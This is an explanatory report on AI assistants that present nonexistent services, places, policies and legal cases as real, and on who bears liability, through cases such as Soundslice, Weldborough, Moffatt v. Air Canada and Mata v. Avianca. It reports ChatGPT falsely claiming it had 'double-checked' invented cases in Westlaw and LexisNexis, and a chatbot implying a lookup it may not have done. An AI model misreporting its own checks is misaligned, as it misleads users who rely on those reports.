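# When AI assistants recommend solutions that do not exist, and who is responsible when people act on them

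## Advice that names options that do not exist, and the parties involved

People now ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini how to claim a refund, where to go walking, or which program will open a file. These assistants run on language models, computer systems that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. Some of their answers present a service, rule, place or product feature as available when it sounds right but does not exist. This report calls these invented options. Someone who acts on one may lose money or time, or suffer worse harm. Lawyers, companies and researchers disagree about whether the loss should fall on that person, the organisation that offered the assistant, or the company that built the model.

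Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that musicians can play and edit. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how the site's founder, who checks the error logs for badly scanned images, found screenshots of ChatGPT conversations there in 2025. They showed ASCII tablature, which writes guitar music in keyboard characters, with rows of hyphens for the strings and numbers for the frets. The scanner could not read it. Five to ten such images arrived each day for a month or two, according to PC Gamer, which cited an interview Holovaty gave to the news site 404 Media. He could not explain them for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself. Its answer included instructions to open a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played, using a feature Soundslice did not have.

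The answer was wrong about only one file format. Holovaty, commenting on the forum Hacker News as adrianh, pointed out that Soundslice had supported tablature for more than ten years, with its own editor and importers for several other formats. A guitarist who looked around the site before signing up would have seen tablature everywhere and had little reason to doubt the answer.

Holovaty considered putting disclaimers all over the product, but the company instead wrote the importer, which had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year, and mentioned it on the scanning page. He was glad to add a useful tool but felt that "our hand was forced in a weird way". Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, thought this was easier than persuading OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from inventing the feature. The solution worked because the missing feature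 was a modest piece of software and the company that received the complaints could write it.

### What separates an invented option from other bad advice

A lot of bad advice concerns things that do exist. Two travellers in Japan used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up a mountain, and it gave them the wrong operating hours for the ropeway down, so they were stuck at the top in the dark. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) describes this case among several from the travel business. Checking only that the ropeway existed would not have caught the error.

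Users can have trouble telling outdated advice, which was once correct, from invented advice. A help page by the security-software company Trend Micro, for example, warns customers that a menu or setting in an AI answer may be missing from their version of the product, or may never have existed in any Trend Micro product. The customer cannot find the option in either case, but more current information would correct only the outdated advice.

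Holovaty wrote that ChatGPT was "outright lying" to people, but strictly speaking, a liar believes a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines AI hallucination by the lack of such intent, as plausible but false output with no belief or communicative goal behind it. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a paper Willison quotes, goes a little further, denying that the chatbot has any "intention to convey truths" even when its answers are correct.

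Assistants sometimes pass on a deception that a person created. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that chatbots and search engines have directed consumers to sham call centres posing as airlines, travel platforms and banks, including a fake Lufthansa line. Assistants can also pass on fiction that was not meant to deceive. In December 2024 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, gave a release date for a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*. The date came from a wiki where fans post sequels they have imagined. Some readers objected when Willison called this a hallucination, since the model had summarised its source correctly. He agreed about the model but still applied the word to the search product as a whole, because it had made a false statement about the world. The distinction is of no interest to a parent who has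 promised the children a film, but it matters for deciding where to put the safeguard.

That quarrel is part of a larger one about vocabulary. In a passage Willison quotes, Mike Caulfield, who devised a widely taught method for checking online claims, complains that "hallucination" has become "nearly worthless". The word first meant content made up out of nothing, but people now apply it to any error or poor summary. Writers who prefer "confabulation" usually object instead that hallucinating means perceiving something that is not there, and a model answering a typed question perceives nothing. Neurologists use "confabulation" for cases where a patient with a damaged memory fills a gap with a detailed, false recollection, without meaning to deceive. That is closer to what a model does, though the patient believes the story, and people dispute whether a model believes anything.

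### Kinds of invented option and what they have cost

AI assistants often invent product features like the Soundslice import when they give technical support. Trend Micro lists made-up menu paths, configuration settings and fixes for error codes as examples, and warns that a customer who follows them may break a working configuration or leave a computer unprotected. It doesn't say how many customers have done so.

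Invented places have drawn more attention, perhaps because people travel to them. In July 2025 the website of Tasmania Tours, an Australian operator, carried an article recommending Weldborough Hot Springs as a "peaceful escape" in the forests of northeast Tasmania, and listed them alongside a real thermal spring in the south of the island. Weldborough, a former tin-mining village with a hotel and a freezing river, has no hot springs. Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel, told CNN that the first few calls came in September. She was soon taking about five a day, and at least two or three people were arriving at the hotel each day to look for the springs (Ralphs, 2026, *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*). One party of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour. The visitors lost time and fuel, but the tour company probably suffered most. It described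 the online abuse and the damage to its reputation as "absolutely soul-destroying". Its owner, Scott Hennessy, had outsourced the marketing to a contractor that used AI. He normally reviewed each post but was out of the country when this one appeared.

Two tourists in Peru came closer to danger when they set out without a guide for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. They had paid about €140 to reach a remote rural road on the way. A local guide overheard their plans and stopped them.

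Some of the nonexistent options are company policies and offers. The chatbots of Air Canada and the code editor Cursor stated rules that their companies did not have. In August 2025, customers of Stefanina's, a family pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, began asking for deals they had read about in Google's AI Overview, including a second pizza for $4 and a large pizza at the price of a small one. "We've never offered that special," Eva Gannon, whose family runs the restaurant, told WSB-TV. In a Facebook notice reproduced by the trade magazine PMQ, the restaurant asked people not to use Google AI to look up specials, complained that customers were yelling at employees, and said it would not honour the offers.

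A wrong telephone number for a business counts as an invented option even though the number itself is usually real, because the caller wants a way to reach the business and the number does not provide one. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses, after Gemini and ChatGPT gave his private number as their contact. Gizmodo (2026), drawing on an article by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that a programmer in Israel also received customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. The working assumption in that account is that such numbers come from personal data in the models' training text. If so, the models reproduced real numbers and invented only their connection to the businesses.

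Models also name software packages that nobody has written, and an attacker can then publish a malicious package under the same name. Invented legal remedies are harder to document. The closest well-documented example is invented case law, which looks like a ground for relief to someone without a lawyer. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings in which courts confirmed that a filing contained such material. Willison noted 116 entries in late May 2025 and 168 by early July. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for a centre at Stanford Law School, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. In one dispute, a trial judge issued an order based on fake decisions, which an appeals court had to stop.

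These cases show that people act on invented options, and roughly what happens next, but not how often this occurs. In October 2026, the news site 404 Media found that ChatGPT had sent people with computer problems to the site's newsroom for technical support, which it does not offer. The site had received dozens of messages that looked AI-generated over several months, but according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026), it did not estimate how often such referrals occur. The tourism researcher Anne Hardy told CNN that studies suggest 90 percent of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. That figure covers every kind of mistake, and much of what Hardy had seen herself concerned the length or difficulty of real walks, so it does not measure how many itineraries include places that do not exist.

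### How a model comes to name something that is not there

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The surrounding program picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is therefore the product p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where each factor is the probability of one token given those before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text in its training collection more probable, and later rounds favour answers that score well with human or automatic graders. No step in generating the answer checks whether a named thing exists. After a passage about hearing guitar tablature played aloud,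 the name of a website known for tablature is a likely continuation whether or not the site accepts that format, and the sentence is equally fluent either way. Many assistants can now search the web or a company's documents first and add what they find to the text that the model continues. Shao accepts that this improves accuracy but expects errors to persist because the model still chooses each word by its likelihood. A search can also return fiction, as happened with the *Encanto* summary. Engineers can add a lookup that checks each name before the user sees it, but they have to build it outside the model.

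### Developer, deployer, user, and the business in the answer

Arguments about who should pay often involve three roles. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the business or public body that makes an assistant available to people, and the user is the person who asks it for help and may act on the answer. Who fills each role depends on the setting.

With a general assistant, the first two parties are usually the same company. OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and offers ChatGPT to the public, and the guitarists who went to Soundslice were ChatGPT users. Users can ask about anything, so OpenAI has no list of every website's features to check answers against.

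A company's own chatbot is different because the company knows its rules, or at least has them written down. The company often licenses the model from a developer and supplies the documents and instructions itself. In December 2025, The Observer tested the chatbot of Trainline, a British seller of rail tickets. The chatbot's reply began "I've looked up the terms and conditions" and confirmed that the ticket carried no age restriction. A passenger would naturally assume it had searched them. But the model generates that sentence in the same way as every other, and only the software around it determines whether a search took place. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when their chatbots lack an answer and invent something that sounds like policy.

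In the third setting, the assistant is an agent that carries out steps itself, so something can happen before anyone reads the suggestion. Programmers already see a mild form of this when coding agents try commands that do not exist. In an account Willison quotes, Steve Yegge watched which commands agents tried with Beads, the tool he made for them, and wrote the missing ones until nearly every guess was correct. He had in effect made the Soundslice remedy a standing policy. A failed command does little harm, but other actions can affect strangers. *Gemini estrena una función que hace llamadas por ti desde el móvil* (Miranda, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google gave Gemini a feature that makes real phone calls for the user. Given the wrong number from the Spanish case, such an agent would itself call the engineer, and its user might learn of the mistake only afterwards.

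The person who acts on an AI assistant's answer is not always the person who asked for it. The people who drove to Weldborough had read a tour company's website, and the company had got the text from a contractor. According to hey.paris' *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend*, an account by the business affected, staff at the Australian bank CBA used the public version of ChatGPT to look up a phone number for a customer and passed it on. The number belonged to a director of Secret Lab, an unrelated client of the bank. The bank's employee was the user, and the customer who relied on the answer may never have known it came from an AI system.

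The business named in the answer is often harmed too, though it may have no dealings with the developer and no say in what the assistant produces. Soundslice lost programming time and, in Holovaty's view, its reputation suffered. Stefanina's had to argue with customers at the counter, and would have lost money if it had honoured the deals. Probert answered calls every day about an attraction that a company in another state had advertised, and offered free beer to anyone who found it. A private person such as the Spanish engineer has even fewer options, since he can't build the missing service and has no customers to notify.

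### Four legal terms

Negligence is harming someone to whom one owes a duty by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Liability for negligence is based on fault, which the injured person normally has to prove. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was.

Reasonable reliance is the test of whether a person was sensible to act on a statement without checking it. The answer can depend on who made the statement and how much was at stake. It may differ, for example, between a traveller who trusts a tour operator's page about its own region and one who sets out for a remote canyon without a guide, based on a chatbot's itinerary.

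Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. In negligence cases, courts in many countries compensate it much more sparingly than physical injury. Most of the losses in these cases are purely economic, from the €140 in Peru to the fuel used on the way to Weldborough. If the hikers in Japan had been injured in a fall while descending in the dark, the resulting losses would not have been purely economic.

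## The case for making users check before they act

The two tourists who set out for an invented canyon in Peru learned that it didn't exist as soon as a local guide heard where they were going. They could have asked a guide before they paid for the journey. On one view, that is enough to make them responsible, because people who act on an assistant's answer should check it first and bear the loss if they don't.

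The argument starts from the idea that users often know more than developers about how an answer will be used. An assistant may describe the same mountain path to a novelist and to a hiker preparing to walk it. Only the hiker can come to harm, and the developer often cannot tell the two apart. The hiker also knows things the assistant was not told, such as whether a guide is coming.

Checking an answer is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of a check that would reveal the mistake. If one answer in a hundred names something that doesn't exist, and a check takes a dollar's worth of time, the user should check whenever a mistake would cost more than $100. The guitarists who went to Soundslice had no reason to check because they risked only a few minutes, while people heading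 for a remote canyon without a guide had a very good reason. On this argument, the user should decide whether to check, and live with the result, because only the user knows L.

Expecting users to check also respects adults who choose their own sources of advice. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and had used language models for support. A cautious company might turn such people away, but the interviewees had set their own limits. They used the models for everyday worries or loneliness, and thought them inadequate for trauma and suicidal thoughts. Purohit and Heuer regard this as competent use. But the interviewees could compare the answers with their earlier experience of therapy, while most visitors to Tasmania have no comparable knowledge of its hot springs. Purohit and Heuer also ask whether safety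 should be the responsibility of individuals or of companies and regulators.

Finally, if developers had to compensate every user misled by an answer, they would probably charge more or refuse more questions, and users who check would be paying for those who don't. A solicitor's fee helps pay for insurance against clients' claims, while ChatGPT and Gemini answer similar questions for free. How much more developers would charge depends on how often answers cause losses, which the known cases don't show. If one answer in 10,000 led to a loss of $200, compensation would cost two cents an answer, or $6 a month for someone who asks ten questions a day. At one in 1,000, it would cost $60 a month, and a free service would be hard to sustain.

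### What users agree to, and what they see on the screen

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), people who use ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it. They also agree not to treat it as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Under the March 2023 terms (OpenAI, 2023), users "should" evaluate the output. Users also accept that they act on the output at their "sole risk". OpenAI excludes liability for indirect losses and limits its total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, so the limit for someone with a free account is $100.

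Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Americans who use Claude agree not to rely on any output "without independently confirming" its accuracy. Anthropic also warns that outputs may appear accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity" and still be materially wrong, which is especially relevant to invented solutions. As far as the law allows, it excludes liability for both direct and indirect damages and caps its total liability at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater.

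In its American terms of service, which it admits are "tempting to skip", Google (2026) does not guarantee that its services are accurate, and it tells people not to rely on them for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. It caps its liability at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Google puts its advice about checking on a help page, *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, where it admits that Gemini can "hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual" and asks users to double-check what Gemini produces about people.

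Anthropic says its limits are essential and that it would not offer the service on these terms without them. That is the argument from price in a company's own words, but OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* weaken it. Under those terms, consumers have the same duty to evaluate output, yet OpenAI promises them "reasonable skill and care" and accepts responsibility for loss that was reasonably foreseeable when they signed up. The $100 cap applies only to business use. OpenAI warns in the same document that output may not reflect "real people, places, or facts", so a lawyer could argue that a loss from an invented place is foreseeable. OpenAI would presumably answer that it told the user to check.

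British users of Claude have a separate version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in which the company accepts liability for foreseeable loss caused by its own negligence. It caps most claims at £100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, but does not cap claims for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Both companies continue to serve these customers, so they can evidently offer cheap advice while accepting more liability than they do in the United States. They may expect few people to claim, however, so their example does not show what would happen if courts compensated every error.

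Users don have these documents open when they ask about a refund. They see a line of small print, and its wording has become milder. *Appendix 2*, a supplement hosted by the publisher Springer Nature, includes a screenshot of a notice from ChatGPT's free research preview, which described the system as "not intended to give advice". By June 2024, when the blogger mvark (2024) collected the warnings of several assistants in *AI Disclaimers*, ChatGPT's had become "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude's was similar and asked users to double-check responses, while Gemini's mentioned inaccurate information "including about people".

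### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have enforced a duty to check most strictly against lawyers, beginning with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart injured his knee on one of its flights. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had brought it too late. Mata's lawyers replied with a brief that cited precedents in his favor, several of which neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge could find. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT.

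Schwartz had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. Willison quotes a reply about one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and said that, "upon double-checking", the case was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, although ChatGPT had no access to either.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Schwartz, his firm and his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the filing, to pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers for not reading the cases and, above all, for standing by them after the court had asked questions. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that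 the law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports what they say.

Legal cases involving false citations generated by AI are now routine. In *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee (2026) added seven cases to his UK count in September 2026. He includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so his count is not comparable with Charlotin's international database of confirmed rulings, which had 168 entries in July 2025.

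Penalties can now far exceed the $5,000 in *Mata*. A Canadian lawyer who used fabricated citations must pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, the province's legal regulator. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called it the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. In New York, a federal judge ended a case over an attorney's false citations and later ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The attorney had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court counted at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. In June 2026, a judge removed lawyers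 from a case in which both sides had used AI to argue (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

Judges take some account of who had a real chance to check. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct with a brief containing invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

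The growing tally does not prove that sanctions fail to deter, because more lawyers now use AI and more opponents look for its mistakes. Still, these are trained people who can look up a citation in minutes and who risk their own money if they don't. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with written rules for AI use, which had trained over 200 of its staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. The cases he cited were real, so confirming that they existed would not have helped.

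### Why a lawyer's duty does not automatically bind everyone else

Lawyers have a duty to verify what they sign because they hold a licence, charge for their judgment and owe duties to the client and the court, who both rely on it. The sanctions protect the client and the court. Someone who drives to a nonexistent hot spring has mostly harmed themselves, and the law doesn't usually fine people for carelessness that harms only them. The reasoning behind the lawyer's duty also applies to people who pass on an answer in the course of their work, such as the staff at CBA who gave a customer a wrong telephone number from ChatGPT.

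Laypeople also have fewer reliable ways to check an answer. A lawyer who can't find a case in Westlaw has good evidence that it doesn't exist, but a passenger who can't find a refund rule on an airline's website may have looked on the wrong page. People also often consult an assistant because they don't know the subject. The economist Joshua Gans points out that asking users to check sends them back to their ordinary tools: a Google search, their own intuition or someone who seems to know. None of these is reliable, and they will help least when the user knows nothing about the subject.

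Rule 11 also binds people who represent themselves in court, but a reasonable inquiry is less demanding for someone with no legal training than for a lawyer, and judges can take that into account. A similar standard could apply outside court. A travel agent would be expected to check more than a tourist, and a tourist planning a week in the mountains more than one looking for a café.

### Sharing the loss with a careless user

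A court can also divide a loss between the company and the user. Contributory negligence means that the claimant's own failure to take reasonable care helped cause the loss. Under the old common-law rule, any such failure defeated the whole claim, and a few American states, including Maryland and Virginia, still apply that rule. Most other states, like England since 1945, reduce the damages in proportion to the claimant's share of responsibility.

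Suppose an assistant recommends a music festival that doesn't exist, and a traveller loses $2,000 on flights and a hotel. A court finds the company negligent but assigns the traveller 40 percent of the fault for not looking for the festival's own website before booking. The traveller recovers $1,200 and bears the other $800. With a 60 percent share, the traveller would recover $800 in some places and nothing in the many American states that bar a claimant who was mostly to blame. In Maryland the traveller would get nothing in either case. The terms of use could matter more than the split of fault. If the advice came from a free ChatGPT account in the United States and the court enforced OpenAI's cap, the $1,200 would shrink to $100 at most.

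A user's failure to check can also defeat a claim entirely, not just reduce the damages. Someone claiming that a careless statement caused them purely financial loss normally has to prove that they reasonably relied on it, so the claim fails if the court thinks it was unreasonable to trust the answer at all. Much therefore depends on how courts regard warnings, and so far they differ. A court in Munich rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, while one in Hangzhou gave weight to the developer's warnings.

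### Unread terms, helpful products and fixed warnings

The most familiar objection is that nobody reads the terms. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) predict that users will click warnings away as they do cookie banners, though experiments on whether people heed warnings are a better guide. Defenders of user responsibility can reply that nobody needs to read a contract to know that chatbots make mistakes, just as nobody needs a notice to know that strangers online may lie. Sadeddine and colleagues partly agree, since they consider teaching people to verify answers the best long-term solution. But they don't accept that developers can hand over all responsibility by contract. They point out that if a model systematically defamed a public figure, the terms would absurdly make the users who received the defamatory answers liable.

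A second complaint is that companies market their assistants as helpful while warning in the terms that they are unreliable. In its terms for the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft (2025) calls the assistant "your personal AI companion" and later says it is "for entertainment purposes only". After users mocked the second phrase, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's origins in the Bing search engine and promised to change it, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*.

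OpenAI's reply is more consistent. Its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* recommends using ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, has called it a second opinion and said OpenAI will keep telling people to double-check until it is provably more reliable than human experts in every field (reported by Free Press Journal). Telling users to check is a fair defence when options are hard to find but easy to confirm. An assistant that suggests five little-known walks has saved the user an evening, even if the user then spends ten minutes looking each of them up. It is a poor defence when confirming the answer means repeating the whole search, as it often does with a company's rules.

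The objection to fixed warnings is harder to answer. In the earlier arithmetic, the user knows L but needs some idea of p, and a warning that appears under every answer doesn't help them tell which answers are more doubtful. If one answer in a hundred is wrong and each check takes five minutes, someone who checks every answer spends more than eight hours to catch one mistake. Sensible people will ignore the warning most of the time. "Check important info" at least allows for this, because users can check only when the stakes are high, but they can still suffer moderate losses, such as an afternoon's detour to Weldborough, from answers they had no reason to suspect.

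In *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, Willison proposed warnings that depend on what the user has asked. He pointed out that a company could add them without changing the model. The programmer Max Woolf built a prototype, and by July 2023 Willison had noticed tips of this kind in Claude. When Schwartz asked about *Varghese*, a notice that ChatGPT couldn't search legal databases would have been far more informative than a general warning that it could be inaccurate. Many assistants can now search the web, so asking a follow-up question is a better check than it was in 2023, but the user still has to open the source to see whether it supports the answer.

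Some people never get the chance to check. Microsoft makes users "solely responsible" for actions that Copilot takes at their request, and Anthropic has a similar clause for Claude, but an agent may act on an invented option before its user has read about it. Choosing to delegate is a reason to hold users responsible for risks they understood, but a weaker reason to hold them responsible for a telephone number the agent made up. The Spanish engineer whose phone kept ringing and the staff at Stefanina's had not agreed to anything, and no warning to users could have protected them.

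It is also odd to expect users to check an answer that comes from the business that made the rule. A traveller who doubts what ChatGPT says about a rail ticket can ask the rail company, but one who used the rail company's own chatbot has already asked the company.

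## The case for holding the deploying institution responsible

A company decides whether to put a chatbot on its website, which supplier to use, which questions the chatbot will take and which documents it can draw on. Its customers have no part in these decisions. The company also keeps the money it would have paid people to answer the same questions. Because it wrote its own refund policy, it can see that an answer about refunds is wrong without doing any research. On this view, the company should stand behind the chatbot's answers as it would behind a clerk's, and should compensate a customer who loses money by relying on a policy the chatbot invented.

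*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) appeared in *The Guardian* after a Munich court held Google liable for its AI summaries. It argues that AI agents are agents of the person or organisation that deploys them, and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hires writers is liable for their mistakes, and it must keep a contract that its human agent signs. If companies were not similarly liable for software, they would have a reason to replace people with it even where it did the job worse.

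Suppose, for illustration, that a telephone call costs an airline $5 and a chatbot's answer costs 50 cents. If one answer in 1,000 invents a rule that costs the customer $650, the expected loss is 65 cents an answer, so the airline could cover every loss and still save $3.85 on each. At one in 100, the expected loss is $6.50, more than the $4.50 the chatbot saves. The airline would then go back to telephones if it had to pay for the chatbot's mistakes, but would keep the chatbot if customers bore the losses. Schneier and Sanders write that liability could make some uses of AI unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and that they are "OK with this outcome."

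### Apparent authority

In law, an agent is someone who can act for another person, for example by signing a contract in that person's name. Under the rule of apparent authority, a company can be bound by an agent who had no permission to act, if the company's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent had it. A shop assistant who promises a refund that the manager has forbidden may bind the shop, because the shop put them behind the counter. The shop is not bound by an impostor who phones customers and claims to work there, because it did nothing to create that belief.

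A chatbot that answers refund questions under an airline's logo looks a lot like a shop assistant who speaks for the shop. Google's AI Overview was closer to an impostor when it made up pizza deals at Stefanina's. The restaurant had done nothing to suggest that Google could set its prices, so it had good grounds for refusing to honour the deals.

Strictly, though, a chatbot can't be anyone's agent, because an agent has to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that judges often consult, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Schneier and Sanders are therefore proposing an analogy. Either view usually makes the company the defendant, because a statement it makes through an instrument is its own, but the customer's remedy may differ. A company bound by an agent's promise has to keep it, however careful the company was. A customer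 who sues over a careless statement has to prove the carelessness and recovers only the resulting loss. In the best-known chatbot case, the tribunal treated the claim as one over a careless statement.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the answer, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the discount by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and C$845.38 to fly back, then applied for the refund and disputed it with the airline by email over the winter. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used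 "misleading words".

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024 on written submissions. He treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. Such a duty is easy for a customer to prove, but would be harder for someone who had no dealings with the defendant.

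The statement was untrue. Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which the chatbot linked to in its answer, ruled out claims after the journey.

On the question of care, Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot". He did not say what testing or supervision would have been enough, and Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked. In effect, he inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot and the page, which comes close to liability without fault.

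Rivers also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. The link is the strongest fact against Moffatt, because checking it would have taken one click. Rivers did not consider reducing the damages for his failure to check, though a judge more sympathetic to user responsibility might have done so.

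Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. An Air Canada employee had quoted about $380 each way over the telephone, and the airline produced no other figure, so Rivers added taxes and charges to that fare and compared the total with what Moffatt had paid. He awarded $650.88, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. (The award seems to be $20 too low, because two of the sums in the decision are each out by $10, to Moffatt's disadvantage.) Air Canada would have refunded about the same amount if the chatbot's rule had been real, so the two legal routes give about the same result in this case.

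Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers observed that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The decision is now famous for that defence, and people often quote his paraphrase as the airline's own words, as Schneier and Sanders do, though Air Canada may never have put it that way. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since companies are regularly held responsible for what their staff tell customers. Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

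A better-prepared airline might have had more success. Air Canada also relied on its conditions of carriage but didn't supply the relevant part, so Rivers never had to decide whether a contract term could have defeated the claim.

The decision also carries little authority. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court, and other judges are free to ignore it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow law academics five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. The chatbot also may not have been a language model. According to Best Lawyers, an Air Canada spokesperson said that it predated generative AI. If so, a person probably wrote the misleading sentence, which is easier to call careless than one generated by a model.

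### The clinic in Hamm

A German court has since dealt with a chatbot that did invent its answers. Aesthetify, a company near Dortmund that offers minimally invasive beauty treatments, is run by two doctors known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them "specialists in aesthetic medicine" and "specialists in aesthetic treatments". It ended all three answers by offering an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany.

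The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked Aesthetify to sign a promise not to repeat the claims, with a penalty if it did, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it altered, but refused to sign the promise or pay. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on every point.

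German unfair-competition law forbids businesses from misleading consumers through their commercial conduct. Aesthetify argued that its chatbot's answers were not its conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human had decided on any of the answers. The judges relied on a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a website that assembled contracts from users' entries. Nobody at that business had looked at the individual contracts either, but its decision to put the software online was enough to make them its conduct. The judges in Aesthetify's case acknowledged that the contract website used passages written by people and that the chatbot perhaps did not, but they thought this made no difference.

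After the complaint, Aesthetify added an instruction to the chatbot's prompt, the standing text that a model receives with each question, telling it to answer neutrally whenever someone used the word *Facharzt* (specialist). It also added a filter that removed the word from answers. The false claims stopped, and the court took this as proof that the company had had enough control over the chatbot all along. American courts would be more cautious, because the federal rules of evidence don't let a claimant use later repairs to prove negligence, although they do allow it to prove control when control is disputed.

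The company also argued that it had no duty to watch for errors it could not foresee. The court replied that such limits protect businesses like online marketplaces against wrongs committed by third parties, and that a company's chatbot is not a third party. Even if the limits had applied, Aesthetify would have lost, because anyone considering cosmetic treatment wants to know how well qualified the doctor is. The company should therefore have expected the question and foreseen that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. An outside firm had built the chatbot and, by Aesthetify's account, had given it only accurate texts from the company's website. Aesthetify was still liable, because under German law the company is responsible for its contractor.

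In its last defence, Aesthetify appealed to user responsibility, arguing that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles. The court found no general experience to support this. It thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. The judges cited no surveys or experiments, so this is an assumption about consumers. They left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

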